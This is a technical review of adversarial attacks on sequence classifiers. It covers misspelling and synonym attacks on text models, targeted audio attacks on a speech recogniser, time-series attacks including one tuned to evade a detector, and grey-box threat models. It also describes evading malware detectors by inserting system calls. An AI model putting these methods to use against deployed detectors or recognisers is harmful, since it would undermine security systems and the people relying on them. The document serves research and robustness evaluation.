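Adding a character in HotFlip shifts only the later characters in the same word, but adding an event to a log can shift all the events after it. Rosenberg and colleagues attacked detectors that classify a program by its sequence of calls to the operating system, in windows of 140 calls. Changing or removing a call could break the program, so their attack only adds calls. Each added call moves the calls after it one position later and pushes the last call in the window into the next one. If the detector uses only the last hidden state, the call pushed out is the one that was closest to the output.

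Papernot and colleagues needed the derivatives for only one position when they replaced a word. Rosenberg and colleagues insert symbols, which changes the symbol at every step from the insertion onwards, so they compare the signs over the whole window. Their method still matches only signs and ignores the size of each difference.

An RNN without a fixed window handles an insertion more smoothly than one with a fixed window. It processes the new symbol, which changes its hidden state, and then processes the remaining symbols in their original order. Describing the insertion as a chain of substitutions can overstate the disturbance, because every shifted symbol then counts as new.

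### Misspelling important words

The remaining attacks use no gradients, only the class probabilities that the target model returns. DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, estimates which words matter and then misspells them. A word-level network treats any word outside its dictionary as "unknown", so the attacker can remove "heart" from the network's input by writing "herat", which a person can still read, instead of searching for a replacement word.

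Gao and colleagues compare several ways to score a word's importance:

- The replace-1 score is the fall in the class's probability when "unknown" takes the word's place.
- The temporal head score is the probability after reading the text up to and including the word, minus the probability just before it.
- The temporal tail score is the probability for the text from that word to the end, minus the probability for the text that starts one word later.
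- The combined score is the head score plus a weighted tail score.

The head score suits an RNN because the network already computes a state after every word. Gao and colleagues note that one forward pass yields all the head scores. But an attacker who sees only the final output would have to submit each shortened text separately.

They tested the scores on eight text datasets, allowing at most 30 character edits per text. One target was a bidirectional LSTM, whose accuracy fell by an average of 68 per cent of its original value with the tail score, 64 per cent with the combined score, 63 per cent with replace-1 and 44 per cent with the head score. Misspelling random words reduced it by only 7 per cent. On a character-level convolutional network, replace-1 was the most effective, with a reduction of 49 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the tail score and 11 per cent for the head score.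 The scores based on reading order therefore worked much better on the recurrent target, though the two networks also took different inputs. In a workshop version of the paper, Gao and colleagues report that accuracy on IMDB fell from 87 to 26 per cent.

A white-box baseline that ranked words by the size of their gradient did worse than most of these scores, reducing the LSTM's accuracy by an average of 16 per cent. (The figures for AG's News are inconsistent, and the average would be 21 per cent if the accuracy listed there is correct.) Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. But their baseline used only the gradient's size and ignored where the "unknown" entry lies. HotFlip's score for a swap to "unknown" would have been a fairer comparison.

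Thirty edits is also a generous limit for short texts, since one edit can be enough to misspell a word. The items in AG's News average 41 words, so the attack could misspell about three quarters of an item. Even so, misspelling random words with the same limit lowered accuracy on this dataset only from 90.5 to 89.3 per cent, while choosing words by the tail score lowered it to 21.3. Texts in the Enron spam dataset average 190 words, so thirty edits could misspell about 16 per cent of them.

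In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) object that a spelling checker in front of the classifier would undo such changes. The trick also has no obvious counterpart in event logs, where a misspelled event type would be an invalid record.

### Searching among synonyms

Ren and colleagues replace words with correctly spelled ones. Their method, PWWS, takes candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It replaces a name with another name of the same type, for example one place with another, taken from texts of other classes. The method has three steps:

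1. For each word, try every candidate and keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct class most. Call this fall ΔP.
2. Measure the word's saliency, which is the fall in probability when "unknown" takes its place.
3. Multiply ΔP by the softmax of the saliencies, sort the words by the result, and replace them in that order until the class changes.

The saliencies influence the order less than the method's name suggests. They are differences between probabilities, and if two words' saliencies differ by 0.3, their softmax weights differ only by a factor of 1.35. Ren and colleagues' results on IMDB are consistent with this. The bidirectional LSTM they attacked was 84.86 per cent accurate before the attack, and all five methods below used WordNet synonyms.

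| Method | Accuracy after attack | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 37.79% | 17.77% |
| Gradient estimate | 14.57% | 12.61% |
| Best synonym, in reading order | 3.57% | 4.34% |
| Best synonym, in order of saliency | 3.93% | 4.68% |
| PWWS | 2.00% | 3.38% |

Most of the improvement came from measuring each synonym's effect instead of estimating it from the gradient. Replacing words in reading order did almost as well as PWWS. On Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics, PWWS reduced an LSTM's accuracy only from 92 to 53 per cent and replaced 35 per cent of the words.

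PWWS's success rate varies widely even on one dataset. On AG's News, about 37 per cent of its attacks on a word-level convolutional network succeeded, judging by Ren and colleagues' figures. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that PWWS, rerun on an RNN, succeeded 79.90 per cent of the time and replaced 15.33 per cent of the words. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the type of network.

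*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm to search for combinations of word replacements. For each change, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It then finds up to eight neighbours of that word in embeddings independent of the target model's. These embeddings are counter-fitted, meaning extra processing has moved synonyms together and antonyms apart. The attack uses a language model to select the four candidates that best fit the surrounding text, then inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class.

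The algorithm makes 60 altered copies of the review in this way. If none fools the classifier, it keeps the best copy and replaces the rest with new ones, each made by combining two parent copies. Copies with a higher probability of the wrong class are more likely to become parents. The algorithm takes each word of a new copy from one of the two parents at random, then makes one more change. It repeats this process for up to 20 generations.

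Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM with mean pooling and 90 per cent test accuracy. They used 1,000 correctly classified IMDB test reviews, limited to 100 words, and changed at most 20 per cent of the words in each. The attack succeeded on 97 per cent of the reviews. It changed 14.7 per cent of the words on average and took 43.5 seconds per successful review. A greedy attack that made the same kind of change without a population succeeded on 52 per cent. The study is better evidence than Papernot and colleagues' experiment because it used unseen reviews and a more accurate network. Its attack changed a similar share of words to theirs, even though it could choose only among near neighbours.

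Researchers still use both approaches. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) combines a genetic search with GloVe, the embeddings Alzantot and colleagues started from, and reports that its attack lowers accuracy more than competing attacks do. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses PWWS on the grounds that people are less likely to notice its changes.

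### Whether the meaning survives

The original papers report that people could still classify the altered texts. Human annotators had a median accuracy of 87.49 per cent on clean news items and 85.71 per cent on items with characters changed by HotFlip. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3 per cent of the answers matched the original sentiment. When PWWS attacked the bidirectional LSTM, human accuracy fell from 93 to 88 per cent, while the model's fell from 86 to 12 per cent.

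These tests show that the changes usually preserve the label, which is a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Reviews that the genetic attack had altered to fool an LSTM averaged 2.70. Texts altered by TextFooler, a greedy synonym attack that they ran on the transformer BERT, averaged 3.28. Morris and colleagues suggest a minimum score of 4. A grammar checker also found that 32 per cent of the genetic attack's texts and 50 per cent of TextFooler's had more errors than the originals.

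The two kinds of result are compatible, because a reader can recognise a garbled review as negative without agreeing that it means the same as the original. Preserving the sentiment may be enough for an attacker who only wants a classifier to label a hostile review as favourable, but a fraudster whose message has to persuade its recipient must also preserve the content.

Sometimes a substitution changes the correct label. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler turned a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that labels the new sentence negative is arguably right, but the attack counts as a success. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap for 85 per cent of ordinary examples, but for only 71 per cent of examples that an attack had constructed.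 Published success rates for synonym attacks therefore probably include some cases in which the classifier was right.

The candidate lists are one source of the problem. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in attacks on a BERT news classifier. Only 20.2 per cent of the replacements were synonyms for the original word as used in the sentence. Another 75.4 per cent were synonyms for a different sense of the word, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in a film review. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense, but PWWS pools them.

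Neighbours in an embedding space were no better. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in the counter-fitted embeddings, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. The genetic attack's lists are probably somewhat better, since the attack takes at most eight neighbours and filters them with a language model. Chiang and Lee also used WordNet to identify synonyms, and a word it does not list as one may still fit.

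Automatic checks catch only some of the bad replacements. Chiang and Lee found that similarity between word embeddings separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but is not much better than chance at separating replacements that match the word's intended sense from those that match another sense. Sentence encoders turn a whole sentence into one vector, which barely changes when a few words are replaced. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

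Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler under stricter limits, raising its minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring a sentence similarity of 0.98 and adding a grammar check. People then rated the preservation of meaning at about 4. The success rate against BERT fell from 85.0 to 13.9 per cent on IMDB and from 93.2 to 5.3 per cent on Yelp reviews. A better search did little to restore the success rate. On a third set of reviews, under the strict limits, the genetic search succeeded 12.0 per cent of the time with over 100 times as many queries as TextFooler's greedy search, which succeeded 10.6 per cent of the time.

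Morris and colleagues report this test only for BERT, so the corresponding figure for an LSTM is unknown. The genetic attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time, but people rated its output at 2.70, so that figure can't be taken as the success rate for changes that preserve meaning.

Changes to a program's sequence of calls need to preserve what the program does, which is easier to check than whether a changed text keeps its meaning. Rosenberg and colleagues added only calls that succeed but have no effect on what the program does. They recorded 18,000 programs before and after the change, and the original calls, their order and their return values were the same in every case.

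## Changing signals, speech and other continuous sequences

Sensor readings and sound samples are numbers, so an attacker can change them in many tiny steps, which is not possible with words. But a single odd reading stands out in a plot, and the altered signal must be one that the sensor could have produced. An attacker working on a live signal also cannot change readings that the classifier has already processed, or use future readings.

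### Steering a sequence of outputs

Papernot and colleagues showed how precise a continuous attack can be. Their sequence had ten steps, each with five input values and three output values. They moved 2 chosen values among the 30 outputs by making large changes to 2 of the 50 inputs.

The result is only qualitative, with no figures for how close the two outputs came to their targets, how far the other 28 moved or how often the method works. The short delay between input and output also made the task easier. In a network with a longer memory, a change to one input would affect many later outputs, so changing only one of them would be harder.

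Their rule for choosing the direction of each change also has a flaw. It multiplies the sign of the derivative by the sign of the desired output y\*. If the output is 0.5 and the attacker wants 0.2, the rule pushes the output up, because 0.2 is positive. Replacing the sign of y\* with the sign of y\* minus the current output would give the right direction.

### Choosing what a speech recogniser transcribes

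In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gained control over much longer outputs. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that feeds 50 frames of audio per second into an LSTM. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched a chosen phrase exactly, because a misspelling such as "sentense" for "sentence" is of little use to an attacker.

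Many frame-by-frame strings produce the same phrase, because the decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Each such string is called an alignment of the phrase. The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of the phrase is the sum of its alignments' probabilities. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of this sum.

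Suppose there are two frames and the target is the single letter "a". The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and gives the rest to the blank. Three alignments produce "a":

- "a" in both frames: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- "a", then blank: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- blank, then "a": 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The phrase has a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 0.22. An attacker who minimises this loss does not have to assign letters to frames in advance. The number of alignments grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but dynamic programming computes the sum of their probabilities efficiently.

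With x as the recording, t as the target phrase and δ as the added sound, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · loss(x + δ, t) subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

Here dB is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the largest absolute sample value, so the constraint limits how loud the added sound can be relative to the recording. The attack starts with a high limit τ, lowers it after each success and stops when it can no longer find a solution. It differentiates through the LSTM and the audio preprocessing back to the raw samples, and adjusts the whole recording at once.

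Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from the Common Voice dataset and chose ten wrong phrases for each. The attack succeeded every time. The average distortion was −31 dB, so the added sound peaked at about 2.8 per cent of the recording's peak. The 95 per cent interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, or from 18 to 0.6 per cent, so some of the changes were probably easy to hear. Carlini and Wagner invite readers to listen to the samples but report no listening test. Making one altered recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when the card processed ten together.

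A second version of the attack reduced the distortion. Minimizing the CTC loss keeps making each letter more certain even when the decoder already outputs it correctly, which adds unnecessary distortion. The second version therefore keeps the alignment that the first version found and stops optimizing a letter once it is the most likely one in its frame. It also gives each letter its own constant c, because some letters are harder to produce than others. The resulting recordings reliably fool only a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. A beam search, which compares several alignments, often produces a phrase close to the target but not identical to it.

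| Aim | Average distortion | Peak of the change relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen phrase, greedy decoder only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Chosen phrase from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB | 13% |
| Empty transcript | −45 dB or quieter | 0.6% or less |

The fast gradient sign method could make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording wrongly, but it could not produce a chosen phrase. Moving the input in the direction of the gradient's sign reduced the loss at first, but the loss then levelled off well short of the target. Carlini and Wagner attribute this failure to the non-linear preprocessing and the many successive LSTM steps. A single linear estimate is often enough to cause a misclassification, but reaching one particular transcript among an enormous number takes many corrections.

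The 100 per cent success rate applies to an attacker who knows every weight and can deliver the altered file directly to the recogniser. The altered recordings stopped working when they were played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Even slight random noise could change the transcript. Carlini and Wagner made versions that survived such noise, but the added sound had to be about 10 dB louder. Versions that survived MP3 compression needed an increase of about 15 dB, which is more than five times the amplitude. They left open whether a recording made for one recogniser would also fool another. Later attacks on speech systems aimed to disturb speech while someone is still talking.

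### Why small changes to a signal are visible

Wang, Du and colleagues changed one value in a photograph and one in a heartbeat recording by the same proportion, 37.72 per cent. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the altered reading is an obvious spike. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels and a lot of fine texture, while the heartbeat recording is a single fairly smooth line of 96 readings.

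They argue that minimising the size of the change is therefore not enough, because the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary may lead to a series that looks unlike others of its class. Their method, *TSFool*, also considers a second measure, the camouflage coefficient. For an altered series x\* whose true class is i and which the classifier assigns to class j, it is

C(x\*) = (‖x\* − m_i‖ / d_i) / (‖x\* − m_j‖ / d_j)

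where m_i is the average of all series in class i and d_i is their average distance from m_i. Suppose x\* is 2 units from the average of its own class and 3 units from that of the wrong class, and d is 2 for both. Then C is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. A value below 1 means that the series is still relatively closer to its true class. Above 1, the wrong label is hardly surprising, and Wang, Du and colleagues regard the attack as a partial failure.

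The coefficient measures how closely a series resembles a class average, not how noticeable a change to it is. A series with one sharp spike can be close to the average overall and still look wrong when plotted.

### How TSFool finds its starting points

*TSFool* starts from series that the classifier already gets wrong. It works in five steps:

1. Build a simplified copy of the RNN, called a weighted finite automaton. The automaton divides the range of input values into narrow intervals and groups the RNN's outputs at each time step into a limited set of states. It then records how often an input in each interval leads from one state to another, and which final predictions go with each state.
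2. Run the RNN and the automaton on a labelled set of series. Keep each series that the automaton classifies correctly and the RNN does not. Since the automaton groups inputs by their visible values, such a series probably looks typical of its true class.
3. For each of these, find the nearest series of the same true class that the RNN classifies correctly. This is the series to alter.
4. Move the correct series towards the misclassified one. Test evenly spaced points between the two, find the neighbouring pair where the label changes, and repeat within that gap until it is very small.
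5. Take the last point that still has the correct label and add a little noise in the same direction, leaving out randomly chosen time steps. Repeat this to produce a batch of altered series.

For example, if the label changes between 30 and 40 per cent of the way from one series to the other, the next round searches only that stretch. Both series belong to the same true class, so the points between them are likely to look like members of that class too.

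The method uses no gradients, but it needs the RNN's output at every time step. Some RNNs provide this. If an RNN gives only a final output but accepts sequences of any length, the attacker can submit the first reading, then the first two, and so on. If such an RNN accepts only sequences of a fixed length, the attacker needs inside knowledge of the model, namely its hidden states and the function that turns them into outputs. In every case, the attacker also needs labelled series, including some that the RNN misclassifies.

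Wang, Du and colleagues tested *TSFool* on LSTM classifiers for ten single-channel datasets and one two-channel dataset, and compared it with nine other attacks. The first six in the table are white-box attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the sign step while keeping the total change within a limit. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump search along the decision boundary using only the classifier's answers, and the transfer attack reuses series made to fool a different network. The table's figures are averages over the ten single-channel datasets, and the size of the change is relative to the range of values in the data.

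| Attack | Success rate | Size of change | Camouflage coefficient | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 72.12% | 37.13% | 1.080 | 0.002 |
| Jacobian saliency map | 83.53% | 15.06% | 0.948 | 1.029 |
| DeepFool | 81.58% | 21.45% | 1.011 | 0.028 |
| PGD | 76.84% | 22.71% | 0.994 | 0.133 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 69.90% | 5.16% | 0.937 | 3.202 |
| Auto-Attack | 80.11% | 22.55% | 0.975 | 0.182 |
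| Boundary Attack | 79.01% | 3.04% | 0.879 | 9.040 |
| HopSkipJump | 83.17% | 3.86% | 0.887 | 12.307 |
| Transfer attack | 19.54% | 7.68% | 1.201 | not given |
| *TSFool* | 87.76% | 4.63% | 0.815 | 0.023 |

*TSFool* makes small changes and runs fast, but its lead in success rate is doubtful. As on ECG200, the best competing success rate equals the classifier's clean accuracy on four of the other five two-class datasets, and on the fifth the two differ by a single series. The competing attacks may therefore have reversed every prediction on those datasets too. When Wang, Du and colleagues ran the other attacks on the series that *TSFool* had selected, the gap between *TSFool* and the best of them, Auto-Attack, was 3.5 percentage points.

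*TSFool*'s lead in camouflage depends on averages that leave out the highest and lowest of the ten datasets. This removes its worst result, a coefficient of 1.60. With all ten datasets included, its average rises to 0.875, slightly worse than Boundary Attack's 0.865.

There were also fewer independent tests than it seems. On every dataset, *TSFool* generated a multiple of 20 series, which suggests that it made 20 near-copies from each starting pair. If so, its 94 per cent success rate on ECG200 comes from seven pairs, and its 100 per cent rate on the two-channel dataset comes from only one.

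Wang, Du and colleagues also asked 65 volunteers to judge altered series. In one study, 57 per cent of the answers matched a series to its true class and 36 per cent to the wrong one. In another, 87 per cent favoured *TSFool* over PGD. But PGD's changes were about five times as large on average, so the second study does not isolate the effect of the camouflage coefficient.

### Hiding changes from a detector

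A more direct test of whether a change is noticeable is to train a second network to detect it. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, attack the classifier and such a detector together. The detector D estimates the probability that someone has altered the series. Each step of the attack is

x ← x + ε sgn(∇[L(x) − α log D(x)])

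where L is the classifier's loss and α sets how much weight the attack gives to hiding. Raising L makes the classifier's answer worse, and raising −log D makes the detector less suspicious.

They train the detector on strong changes first. As long as it is more than 90 per cent accurate, they reduce the attack's step size by a fifth and train the detector again, so it gradually learns to recognise subtler changes.

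They tested the method on six datasets and four kinds of classifier, one of them recurrent. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 against both the classifier and the detector, using one minus the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A higher score means the classifier or detector performed worse. An ordinary repeated sign attack scored 0.861 against the classifier but only 0.239 against the detector. Adding the detector term lowered the classifier score to 0.744 but raised the detector score to 0.878, making the attack somewhat weaker but much harder to detect. An earlier attack that smooths its changes scored 0.618 against the classifier and 0.641 against the detector.

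These figures favour the attacker, because the attack used the gradient of the same detector that scored it. A defender could train a new detector on the concealed series, and the experiment does not show how well the series would escape it. The detector term also did little for SimBA, an attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that random changes leave no regular pattern for a detector to learn.

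The averages combine all four classifiers, so they do not show whether the recurrent one was easier to fool. On one dataset, a third way of combining the two losses worked best on the recurrent classifier and poorly on the other three, so the best way to hide a change may depend on the architecture. *ReLATE+* (2025), a system for choosing robust time-series classifiers, cites work by Galib and Bashyal that found recurrent models highly susceptible.

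Attacks on continuous sequences still usually start from methods developed for images. *GENADA* (2026), which trains a network to generate altered time series, describes the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and PGD as the standard baselines. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) criticises existing attacks for making changes that do not suit every kind of series. It treats preserving smoothness and the dependence between successive readings as an unsolved problem.

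### Signals that a sensor could not produce

An attack can also fail because the altered input does not correspond to any real signal. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The classifier reads two radiation monitors and helps operators rotate a crystal to the angle at which it deflects stray particles into an absorber. It is convolutional, but this problem comes from preprocessing that is also commonly used with recurrent classifiers.

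The system rescales each window of readings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, the readings 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If an attacker working on the rescaled values raises the last value to 1.32, the average is no longer 0, so no set of readings could have produced this input. The system also pads the front of short windows with zeros, which an attacker who controls only the sensor cannot change. Both monitors respond to the same beam, so a realistic disturbance usually affects them together.

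Ignoring these restrictions can make an attack look far more successful than it is. When Fink and colleagues ran PGD on the rescaled values without the restrictions, only 9.5 per cent of the 296 test windows seemed to withstand it. After they converted the altered inputs back into signals and discarded the impossible ones, the figure rose to 76.7 per cent. A reported success rate for a signal classifier therefore means little unless the researchers changed the raw signal or checked that a real signal could produce the altered input.

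Overlapping windows restrict the attacker further, because two successive windows share all but one of their readings, and a shared reading must have the same value in both. Fink and colleagues searched for a single change to the signal that would work across a run of 16 windows. On the one scan they tested, the change consistently shifted the crystal's classification from aligned, which was correct, to partially aligned. A change that must work across many windows is harder to find, but it can mislead an operator who looks for a trend and would ignore one odd classification.

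### Attacking a signal as it arrives

The attacks described so far use the complete sequence, whereas the method of Deka and colleagues works one step at a time and needs no future readings. Its total computation grows linearly with the length of the sequence, as does that of backpropagation through the unfolded network, so its main practical advantage is that the attacker can act immediately.

Deka and colleagues treat the RNN as a system to control, with the added disturbance as the control input. This lets them state two conditions under which a disturbance is certain to drive the hidden state ever further from its normal course. The first is that a gap between the normal and disturbed states would keep growing even if the attacker stopped. For the one-unit network, this means that w(1 − h²), the factor by which each step multiplies a small change in the state, must be greater than 1.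 The second is that the input can always widen the gap.

Both conditions are hard to meet. With w = 0.5 the factor never exceeds 0.5, but small changes to the input can flip the network's answer, so an attack can succeed where the theorem gives no guarantee. With w = 1.5 the factor is above 1 only while h is between about −0.58 and 0.58. No tanh network can satisfy the first condition indefinitely, because its states stay between −1 and 1, so the gap between two of them cannot keep growing.

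The second condition fails whenever there are fewer input values per step than hidden units, as in all four of Deka and colleagues' experiments. Some gaps then lie in directions that the input cannot immediately affect. Even when both conditions hold, they guarantee only that the states move apart, and two different states can still produce the same label.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. One target was a GRU with 50 units that recognised six activities from nine motion-sensor signals with 93.41 per cent accuracy. The attack changed the network's answer for every sitting or standing example and for 85 to 89 per cent of examples of the three kinds of walking, but for only 21 per cent of lying-down examples. The success of targeted attacks depended heavily on the pair of activities. They always made the network classify standing as sitting but never made it classify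 lying down as walking. The network already confused sitting and standing in some unaltered examples, which partly explains the high rates for that pair.

Deka and colleagues also attacked a plain RNN that read images of handwritten digits one row at a time. Its accuracy fell from 96 to 61 per cent with changes of 0.05 per pixel and to 30 per cent with changes of 0.1.

This method assumes that the attacker can intercept each reading and alter it before the classifier receives it. Someone who plays noise into a room cannot do that, because the speech reaches the microphone before the attacker has processed it. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, express this limit as

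r(t) = g(x(1), …, x(t − d − 1))

where r(t) is the noise at time t, g is the attacker's program and d is the delay in processing and playing the sound. An attacker who acts early has heard little of the command, while one who waits has less of it left to disturb.

The attacker's program learns by imitation. A slow search of complete recordings first finds good moments for five noise bursts of 0.01 seconds each. A network with three LSTM layers then learns to predict those moments from the part of the recording it has received so far. It updates its prediction every 0.01 seconds and emits a burst when the predicted moment arrives. The recurrent network belongs to the attacker, and the target is a convolutional network that recognises ten spoken commands. The attacker does not know the target's design but can query it without limit and see its confidence scores.

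The live attack changed the recognised command in up to 43.5 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the slow search. The live program's inability to hear the rest of the recording explains only a small part of this gap. Its bursts were on average 0.1135 seconds away from the moments that the search had chosen, and its predictions were still 0.1091 seconds off when it had the complete recording. Most of the error arose because the program imperfectly imitated a search whose own results varied from run to run. The highest success rate required noise at full volume. Gong and colleagues describe the noise as audible but similar to ordinary loudspeaker interference, and they did not model how sound changes as it travels through a room.

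*ROOM* (2022), a study of attacks under time limits, describes two later ways to save time. AdvPulse prepares a sound in advance, meant to work whatever the speaker says and whenever the sound starts. FAPG uses a trained network to generate noise for a particular recording in a single pass. *ROOM* argues that even a single pass takes too long, because the speech reaches the recogniser before the attacker can generate and send the noise.

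How much a live attacker loses by waiting should depend on how the target model uses its hidden states. If the model uses only the last hidden state, the inputs that matter most arrive when the attacker has already seen most of the sequence. If it averages all its hidden states (mean pooling), an attacker who waits loses more.

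## What a grey-box attacker is assumed to know

Attacks on recurrent classifiers require very different amounts of knowledge. Carlini and Wagner used every weight of the speech recogniser they attacked, whereas DeepWordBug needs only the class probabilities the target model returns. Researchers have used "grey-box" for almost anything between these extremes.

In the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including any defences, and a black-box attacker has little or none beyond the ability to query it. For grey-box attacks, NIST gives examples instead of a definition. The attacker may

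- know the architecture but not the weights
- know the architecture and the weights but not the training data
- have data distributed like the training data and know the feature representation, meaning how the system turns raw input into the numbers that the model receives.

An attacker who knows the architecture and weights can compute exact gradients, and so can use the white-box attacks described so far without seeing the training data. One who knows only the architecture first has to train a substitute model.

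### Conflicting uses of the term

In Longari and colleagues' study of car networks, the grey-box attacker has the target's full training data, perhaps from a leak, but does not know its architecture. *Spartan Networks* (2018) describes nearly the opposite case, an intruder whose restricted server account shows the training code but not the weights. *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) lists three conflicting definitions of "grey-box" and adopts the one that gives the attacker the most knowledge, in which the attacker knows the architecture and weights and is unaware only of the defence. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026), the labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" describe how many of the detector's input features the attacker can see.

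Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, attack convolutional networks that classify brain signals. Their grey-box attacker has the training data, for instance because the developer used a public database. Their black-box attacker buys the product and records its outputs. Both attackers can alter the signal between preprocessing and the classifier, which may be harder than getting the data.

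Two other works use the term for different combinations of knowledge. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) requires knowledge of the feature representation and the average value of each feature in the target's data. In *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the attacker tries to slow down a system built from several models, knows how the models are connected, and can measure each one's outputs and running time.

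*TSFool* is grey-box because it needs only queries against some RNNs, but access to the hidden states and output function of others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such access is white-box knowledge, but point out that the method never needs the cell type, the architecture or the full set of weights. Someone who can read a network's hidden states can probably read its weights too, so when the method needs the hidden states, it suits a developer testing a model better than an outsider.

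The term "black-box" is also used inconsistently. Rosenberg and colleagues use it for their attack on malware detectors, although their attacker knows which system calls the detector monitors and how it encodes them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey that Rosenberg later co-wrote, classifies an attack as grey-box when the attacker knows the features.

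| Work | Its label | Training data | Architecture | Weights | Other knowledge or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longari and colleagues | grey-box | yes | no | no | control of a device on the car's network |
| Longari and colleagues | black-box | similar data | no | no | control of a device on the car's network |
| Zhang and Wu | grey-box | yes | no | no | the preprocessed signal |
| Zhang and Wu | black-box | no | no | no | the preprocessed signal, the target's answers |
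| Rosenberg and colleagues | black-box | similar samples | no | no | monitored calls, their encoding, labels |
| Wang and colleagues | grey-box | labelled series | no | output layer in some cases | scores at every step, or hidden states |
| *Feature Importance Guided Attack* | grey-box | feature averages | no | no | feature representation |
| *Spartan Networks* | grey-box | not specified | yes | no | training code |
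| *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* | grey-box | not specified | yes | yes | everything except the defence |
| Li and colleagues | grey-box | no | connections between models | no | outputs and running time of each model |

A success rate for a "grey-box attack" means little without a list of what the attacker was assumed to know. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) calls for such a list in every grey-box study, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls for one in black-box studies.

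### How an attacker could learn each part

*Wild Patterns* writes the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters or hyperparameters. A hat marks anything the attacker has had to approximate. An attacker who knows the features and algorithm, but has to collect similar data and train new weights, has (D̂, X, f, ŵ). One who also has to guess the algorithm has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The notation makes the assumptions explicit, but it uses one letter for both weights and hyperparameters, which an attacker would learn in different ways.

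The most plausible assumption is that the attacker knows something about the input features, and every attacker needs some of this knowledge. For example, *Wild Patterns* points out that inserting code that never runs has no effect on a malware detector that monitors what a program does. The raw input is obvious for text or speech, but security products disclose less about theirs. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, describe a commercial malware detector that could combine known features, such as system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as reputation scores. They add that security companies tend to keep their features secret rather than their algorithms.

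Keeping the input features secret does not always work. Car makers rarely publish which bits of a message carry which signal, but the car's internal network is unencrypted, so any device attached to it can record the messages. Longari and colleagues infer the layout from how often each bit changes, which lets them tell counters from on-off flags and physical readings. The encoding can be harder to discover than the features. One-hot vectors, which Rosenberg and colleagues used, are easy to guess, but a learned embedding table is part of the model's weights, which a grey-box attacker does not have.

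An outsider can have the exact training data only if the data are public or have leaked. Public data are common in research, but a company is more likely to train its product on private data, for example from customers' computers. Similar data are much easier to get. Longari and colleagues suggest that their black-box attacker could record a car of the same make and model. In their experiments, however, they split each dataset between the target and the attacker. The attacker's data are therefore probably closer to the target's than recordings from a second car would be. NIST lists access to identically distributed data as a grey-box assumption.

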